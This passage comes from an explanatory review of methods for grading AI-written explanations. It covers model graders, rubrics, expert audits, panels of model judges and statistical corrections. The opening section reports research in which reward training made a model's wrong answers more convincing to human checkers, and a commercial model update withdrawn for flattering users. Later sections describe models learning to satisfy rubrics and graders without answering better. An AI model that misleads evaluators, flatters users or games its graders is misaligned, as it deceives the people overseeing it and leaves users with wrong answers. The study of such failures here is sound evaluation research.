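Replacing the model grader with people doesn't remove the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. The rewards came from models that imitated human judgments. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Depending on the source of the judgments, training raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. With one kind of reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a similar test with computer programs, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points.

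*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, later found serious faults in the study's code. The training prompts included so little of each story that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for being convincing but not for being correct. With the full stories and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

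The re-examination covered only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with people, but it does mean that the original figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. Still, a reward model without access to the story is in much the same position as a voter who can't check an explanation, and training under those conditions did make wrong answers more convincing.

Commercial models have also had this problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. The re-examination also accepts that training on users' feedback has rewarded misleading behaviour in practice.

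### Why a good ranking grader can be a bad target

A grader that makes mistakes can still rank existing models correctly if it overrates them all about equally. Training a model on its grades, however, favours whichever answers the grader overrates.

Suppose a grader mistakenly gives credit for the mechanism in 1 of every 20 answers that lack it. That would do little harm to a ranking, but it could do more in training. Gunjal and colleagues' model wrote 16 answers to each question. If none contained the mechanism and the grader's errors were independent, the grader would have a 56% chance of wrongly crediting at least one. Training would then make answers like that one more common, and the error rate would rise.

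Mahmoud and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and gave undeserved credit on only 10.3%. Those figures did little to predict the 65% error rate on newly credited criteria, because the model had not yet been trained to earn high grades from GPT-4o-mini. A developer who saw only those figures might reasonably have accepted GPT-4o-mini as a grader.

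Rubrics can also stop being useful once the model has learned to satisfy them. Late in one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric could not favour a deeper answer over a shallower one.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to judge the trained model by **held-out criteria**, which are not used in training. These need to differ in kind from the training criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's score rose even on the case-specific HealthBench criteria, which were new to it, and the decline showed only on the criteria about the right decision. For the boiling question, a second list of facts would be a poor check on training with the first. A better check would be whether the answer lets a reader work out what happens in a pressurised hut. Developers also have to use such a check sparingly,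 because it becomes another target if they keep choosing whichever version scores best on it.

Held-out criteria only detect the problem. To reduce it, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group and avoided a stated failure. The score on the doctors' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. For explanations, all the links of a mechanism could form one group, so an answer that missed one link would earn no credit for the others.

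Other researchers **revise the rubric during training** as the model develops new faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but didn't test it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training instead, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each step. Leaving out criteria makes it harder for a model to fit one fixed checklist, but it can't add a missing criterion, as revision can if someone notices the fault. A model that revises the rubric may miss the same faults as the grader. Developers also still need a fixed test to compare versions of the model being trained.

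Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They let the model see the rubric while it writes, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap closely followed the panel's rubric scores and showed when training with the weak grader had stopped helping. But it can't reveal a bad rubric, because a model could close the gap by learning exactly what that rubric rewards.

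Fresh human audits can catch faults in both the grader and the rubric. They need answers from the latest version of the model, because answers from earlier versions won't contain its new faults. The auditors should know the subject, have time to check claims, and compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an audit of this kind.

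Such an audit can be small and still catch a serious decline. If experts preferred the untrained model as often as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did, an audit of 30 pairs would detect the decline about nine times in ten. Judging those pairs would take 8 to 15 hours at the pace of Xu and colleagues' experts. But if experts preferred the untrained model only 55% of the time, a reliable audit would need nearly 800 pairs.

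## Combining human and model grades

Experts have too little time to grade every explanation, and model graders make mistakes that only experts can find, so most developers use both. Experts can write criteria for a model to apply, check a sample of its grades, or make the final decision after a model has pointed out possible flaws. Some developers instead add more model graders and combine their grades by vote.

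### Experts write guidance and models apply it

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that even with a clear rubric, a model grader can miss errors that only an expert would see. A criterion about "logical leaps" is little use to a grader that can't recognise one in the subject. DEER is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. It applies the same 101 rubric items to every report, but for each task an expert also lists what a good report must contain, and a second expert reviews the list.

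One task is about "value iteration", a method for finding the best decisions by repeatedly improving an estimate. One of the 12 points on its grading list requires a proof that each round shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor, and includes the inequality that the proof should reach. A grader that couldn't have derived the inequality can still look for it. The grader's instructions give the list "absolute priority".

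To test this, two experts rated each of 45 reports, three per task. Five models then graded the same reports with increasing amounts of help:

| What the model graders had | Pairs ranked as the experts ranked them | Agreement among the five models (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 68% | 0.46 |
| Five broad qualities | 77% | 0.32 |
| The detailed rubric | 76% | 0.33 |
| The detailed rubric and the expert's list | 84% | 0.55 |

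The detailed rubric worked better than the five broad qualities only when the graders also had the expert's list. The list was not enough on its own either, because agreement fell back to 76% when the team removed the rubric.

Two experts agreed with each other on 79% of pairs, but this doesn't mean that the models graded better than an expert, because the team compared the models with the average of two experts, which is a steadier target than either expert alone. The team also used only 45 pairs, so a gain of 8 percentage points is fewer than four pairs per model.

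The lists brought the models' overall scores closer to the experts', but the test doesn't show that the models caught the errors they had been missing. A list of required content mainly helps a grader notice omissions, and doesn't make it easier to spot a false step that the expert didn't foresee.

The grading list can also be wrong. The list for value iteration asks for a proof that unbounded rewards can break the contraction property, but rewards of any size cancel out of the inequality that defines it. Unbounded rewards can instead make the value estimates infinite, and a report that explained this correctly could lose marks.

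Even so, this is a good use of experts' time. An expert took 1.5 hours on average to read one report, while a model graded it and checked its claims for $0.50 to $1. Developers can also reuse the lists for every new system. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relies on human evaluators, warns that newer models become harder to add as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

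### Models grade and experts audit

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a model scored every participant's work, and two people graded a random 10% of it, or 117 responses. The model's scores correlated with theirs at more than 0.9, which is a strong result, but an audit should also report the average difference between the scores. A sample of this size can easily miss rare failures. If a grader badly misjudges 1 answer in 100, there is about a 31% chance that the sample will include none of those answers.

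Experts can review the answers that the model is least sure about. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) recommends that examiners spend their time defining the rubric and reviewing flagged or borderline cases. However, some of the model's high-confidence marks also differed from the official ones, and a review of flagged cases alone would have missed them. Reviewing flagged answers corrects individual grades, but experts also need to review a random sample to estimate how often the unflagged grades are wrong.

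*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, measured how much human review of a model's uncertain cases can help. A model and paid online raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

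The team chose the confidence cut-off using the same data it used to measure the gain, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. The method also depends on the model having low confidence when its grade is wrong. If the model accepted the story about oxygen and boiling water with high confidence, no person would review it.

### Whether assistance makes people more accurate

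A model can also help a person grade. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's criticisms of an answer found flaws in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.9 instead of 5.6, and took about the same time.

The extra criticism may not improve grading, however, because the largest increases were in minor flaws and complaints about missing content. An assisted grader might mark down a short explanation of boiling water for leaving out pressure cookers, so the grade would measure coverage rather than depth.

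People may also adopt the model's opinion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community discussions. When people worked alone, their majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, they chose 81% to 87% of them. They also felt more confident but didn't work faster.

The team then scored GPT-4 against the assisted labels. Its average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed. The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse, and experts might have resisted the suggestions more than these online workers did. But the increase is strong evidence that developers shouldn't test a model grader against labels from people who have already seen its grades.

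The sentences that Jain and colleagues used had right and wrong answers, so their experiments could measure accuracy separately from agreement. On the 280 difficult sentences, they varied what the raters saw. Search results and quotations from sources raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right, and did not significantly lower it when the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the model was right but did significantly worse than unassisted raters if it was wrong, and these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

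The combination of people and model reached 91.3% overall when people had the quotations to help them, and 89.3% when they had no help. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first round of the study. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with more experienced raters who had no help. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

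These results favour showing graders the evidence without the verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used another safeguard, showing people the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgment, and then having an expert settle the disagreements. For an explanation, a grader could first decide whether it gives a real mechanism, and only then see the passages and sources that the model selects as relevant. The first judgment can still be used to test the model. There is little evidence that either safeguard works for experts who grade long explanations, since Jain and colleagues tested online raters on single sentences.

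### Several model graders vote

If graders make different mistakes, a majority vote should remove many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

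effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake.

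Kohli could identify the panel's best member only because the correct answers were available. A developer without human grades doesn't know which model to pick. Kohli cites an earlier study in which a panel beat the average single grader, so using a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. But with a modest set of human grades, the developer might be able to identify a good grader at lower cost.

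Larger panels have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li found that 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four people would. They also improved small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that compared pairs of answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders, and changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove their shared errors. Kohli's and Li's studies used short classification tasks, and panels could do worse on long explanations if all the models prefer length or a confident tone.

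### Correcting the model's average

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic problem for audits, which is that the average of a small set of human grades is imprecise and the average of a large set of model grades is biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets. It takes the model's average grade on all the answers, then adds the average of human grade minus model grade on a random sample that both have graded.

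Suppose a model grades 2,000 explanations from one system for depth, and its grades average 7.4 out of 10. Experts grade a random 100 of them and give an average of 6.5. The model's grades for those 100 average 7.6, which is 1.1 points too high. The corrected average for all 2,000 is 7.4 − 1.1, or 6.3.

This is lower than the experts' own average because the model rated the sample slightly above the full set, which suggests that the experts happened to get somewhat better explanations than usual. How far to trust that suggestion depends on how well the model grades, so a later version of the method adds a weight, λ:

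estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (model's average on all answers − model's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human grades. When there are many model grades, the best λ is the correlation between the two sets of grades, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human grades and divided by that of the model grades. If the correlation is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 2 points, λ is 0.5 and the estimate is 6.5 + 0.5 × (7.4 − 7.6), or 6.4.

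The experts' grades alone would have a margin of error of about 0.39 points. The original correction has the same margin in this example, so it removes the model's bias but gains no precision over the experts. With the best weight, the margin falls to 0.34, which is what about 131 human grades would give. With unlimited model grades, the value of each human grade rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation:

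| Correlation between human and model grades | What 100 human grades are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The highest correlation between any model's grades and those of the law students who graded human rights reasoning was 0.33. At that correlation, 100 human grades combined with model grades would give only about as much information as 112 human grades alone.

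The relevant correlation is between the grader's and the experts' grades on answers from a single system. If a developer mixes answers from a very good system and a very bad one, almost any grader's grades will correlate well with the experts', but that correlation doesn't help estimate either system's average more precisely.

Each system also needs its own sample of human grades, because a grading model can score one system too high and another too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader with 85% accuracy could still overrate one system by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. At 100 human grades per system, a leaderboard of ten systems would need 1,000.

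The basic method works only if the sample is random, so a developer can't use it on a sample of answers that a model flagged as doubtful. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in this area assumes that earlier votes don't influence which comparisons people see next, although some newer versions allow for that influence.

The correction also applies only to the average. It can improve a leaderboard, but it doesn't show which of the 2,000 explanations the model overrated. It is therefore little help in training, where each answer needs its own reward.

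### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on methods of this kind. If a model grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, then adding model grades can at best halve the number of human grades needed, even if the model grades are unlimited.

For example, suppose a system gives an adequate mechanism in 90 of 100 explanations, and the grader's verdicts are also right for 90 of them. A grader could reach that figure by passing everything, but its verdicts would then add no information. If it instead passed five bad explanations and failed five good ones, combining its verdicts with 100 human verdicts would give an estimate as precise as about 125 human verdicts alone. In the best case, all ten mistakes would be good explanations that it failed, and the equivalent number would be 180. If the system's success rate and the grader's accuracy stayed equal and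 rose toward 100%, the best case would approach 200 but never exceed it.

The proof assumes that the true verdict is yes or no, that the experts grade a random sample, and that the method gives the right answer on average. It also assumes that the grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives a good answer. Comparing those two rates makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as writing one.

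Some of these assumptions fit graded explanations badly. A verdict on one criterion is yes or no, but depth may be scored from 1 to 10. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to model graders that give a probability, but the human verdict still has to be yes or no. For other scales, the correlation formula still shows how much the weighted correction can save.

Grading can also be much easier than explaining. A model that couldn't explain why water boils sooner on a mountain could still check whether an answer mentions vapour pressure. In DeepResearch Bench II, the best system met about 45% of the criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people's verdicts almost 92% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply there. If the grader's mistakes were evenly split between false passes and false fails, 100 human verdicts combined with the model's would be as informative as about 330 human verdicts alone.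 That figure is optimistic, because the comparison with people's verdicts was small and verdicts on the same report aren't independent.

Escaping the limit does not guarantee that a grader will greatly reduce the number of expert grades needed. Two equally good systems each win half of their comparisons, so any grader that does better than chance counts as more accurate than either of them. But if the grader agrees with experts 68% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did on research reports, 100 expert choices combined with the grader's choices are only as informative as about 115 expert choices alone. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare chatbots' answers, the best possible gain was below a factor of two for all six chatbots. They also note that the gain in earlier work was rarely above 50%.

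The limit is higher for better graders. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, its grades can make 100 human verdicts as informative as 400 at most, instead of 200. A criterion that specifies exactly what to look for may therefore save more expert time than a better statistical method.

### Explanations that the experts can't judge

All of these corrections treat the human grades as the truth. Suppose a system explains boiling through entropy, but the available experts know only the explanation based on vapour pressure. They give its answers an average of 6, while a model grader that follows the argument gives them 9. The corrected average will be close to 6, with a smaller margin of error than the experts' grades alone. It estimates the experts' opinion more precisely but still underestimates the quality of the explanations, and collecting more grades from the same experts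 wouldn't fix that.

This can happen even with simple material. The online raters in Jain and colleagues' first round were less accurate than the model, so correcting the model's verdicts towards theirs would have treated many of its correct verdicts as errors.

Correcting the model's grades towards human grades makes sense when the developer wants to know whether readers find an explanation clear. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition the better judges of what people prefer. But a human grade is only evidence about whether the mechanism in the explanation is true, and it can be worse evidence than the model's grade.

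Sometimes graders only need more time or practice. In the fact-checking study, individual raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, and the correct answers came from more careful human raters. A developer can also divide a difficult explanation among specialists, with a chemist checking the claim about entropy and a mathematician checking the derivation, but someone still has to judge whether the verified parts together form an explanation.

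Models can help experts with this by finding sources or pointing out doubtful steps. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a person who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the assistant. The risk is greatest when the expert can't check the argument independently. A critic model from the same family as the system may share its misconceptions, so if it finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that an explanation is sound.

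When experts and the model disagree, the most useful checks are independent of anyone's opinion of the explanation. For example, if an explanation of boiling points based on entropy is right, it should predict the boiling point of a liquid that the answer never mentions, and an experiment can test that. Many historical and legal explanations make no testable predictions. For those, reporting the experts' and the model's grades separately is more honest, because a corrected average would hide the disagreement.
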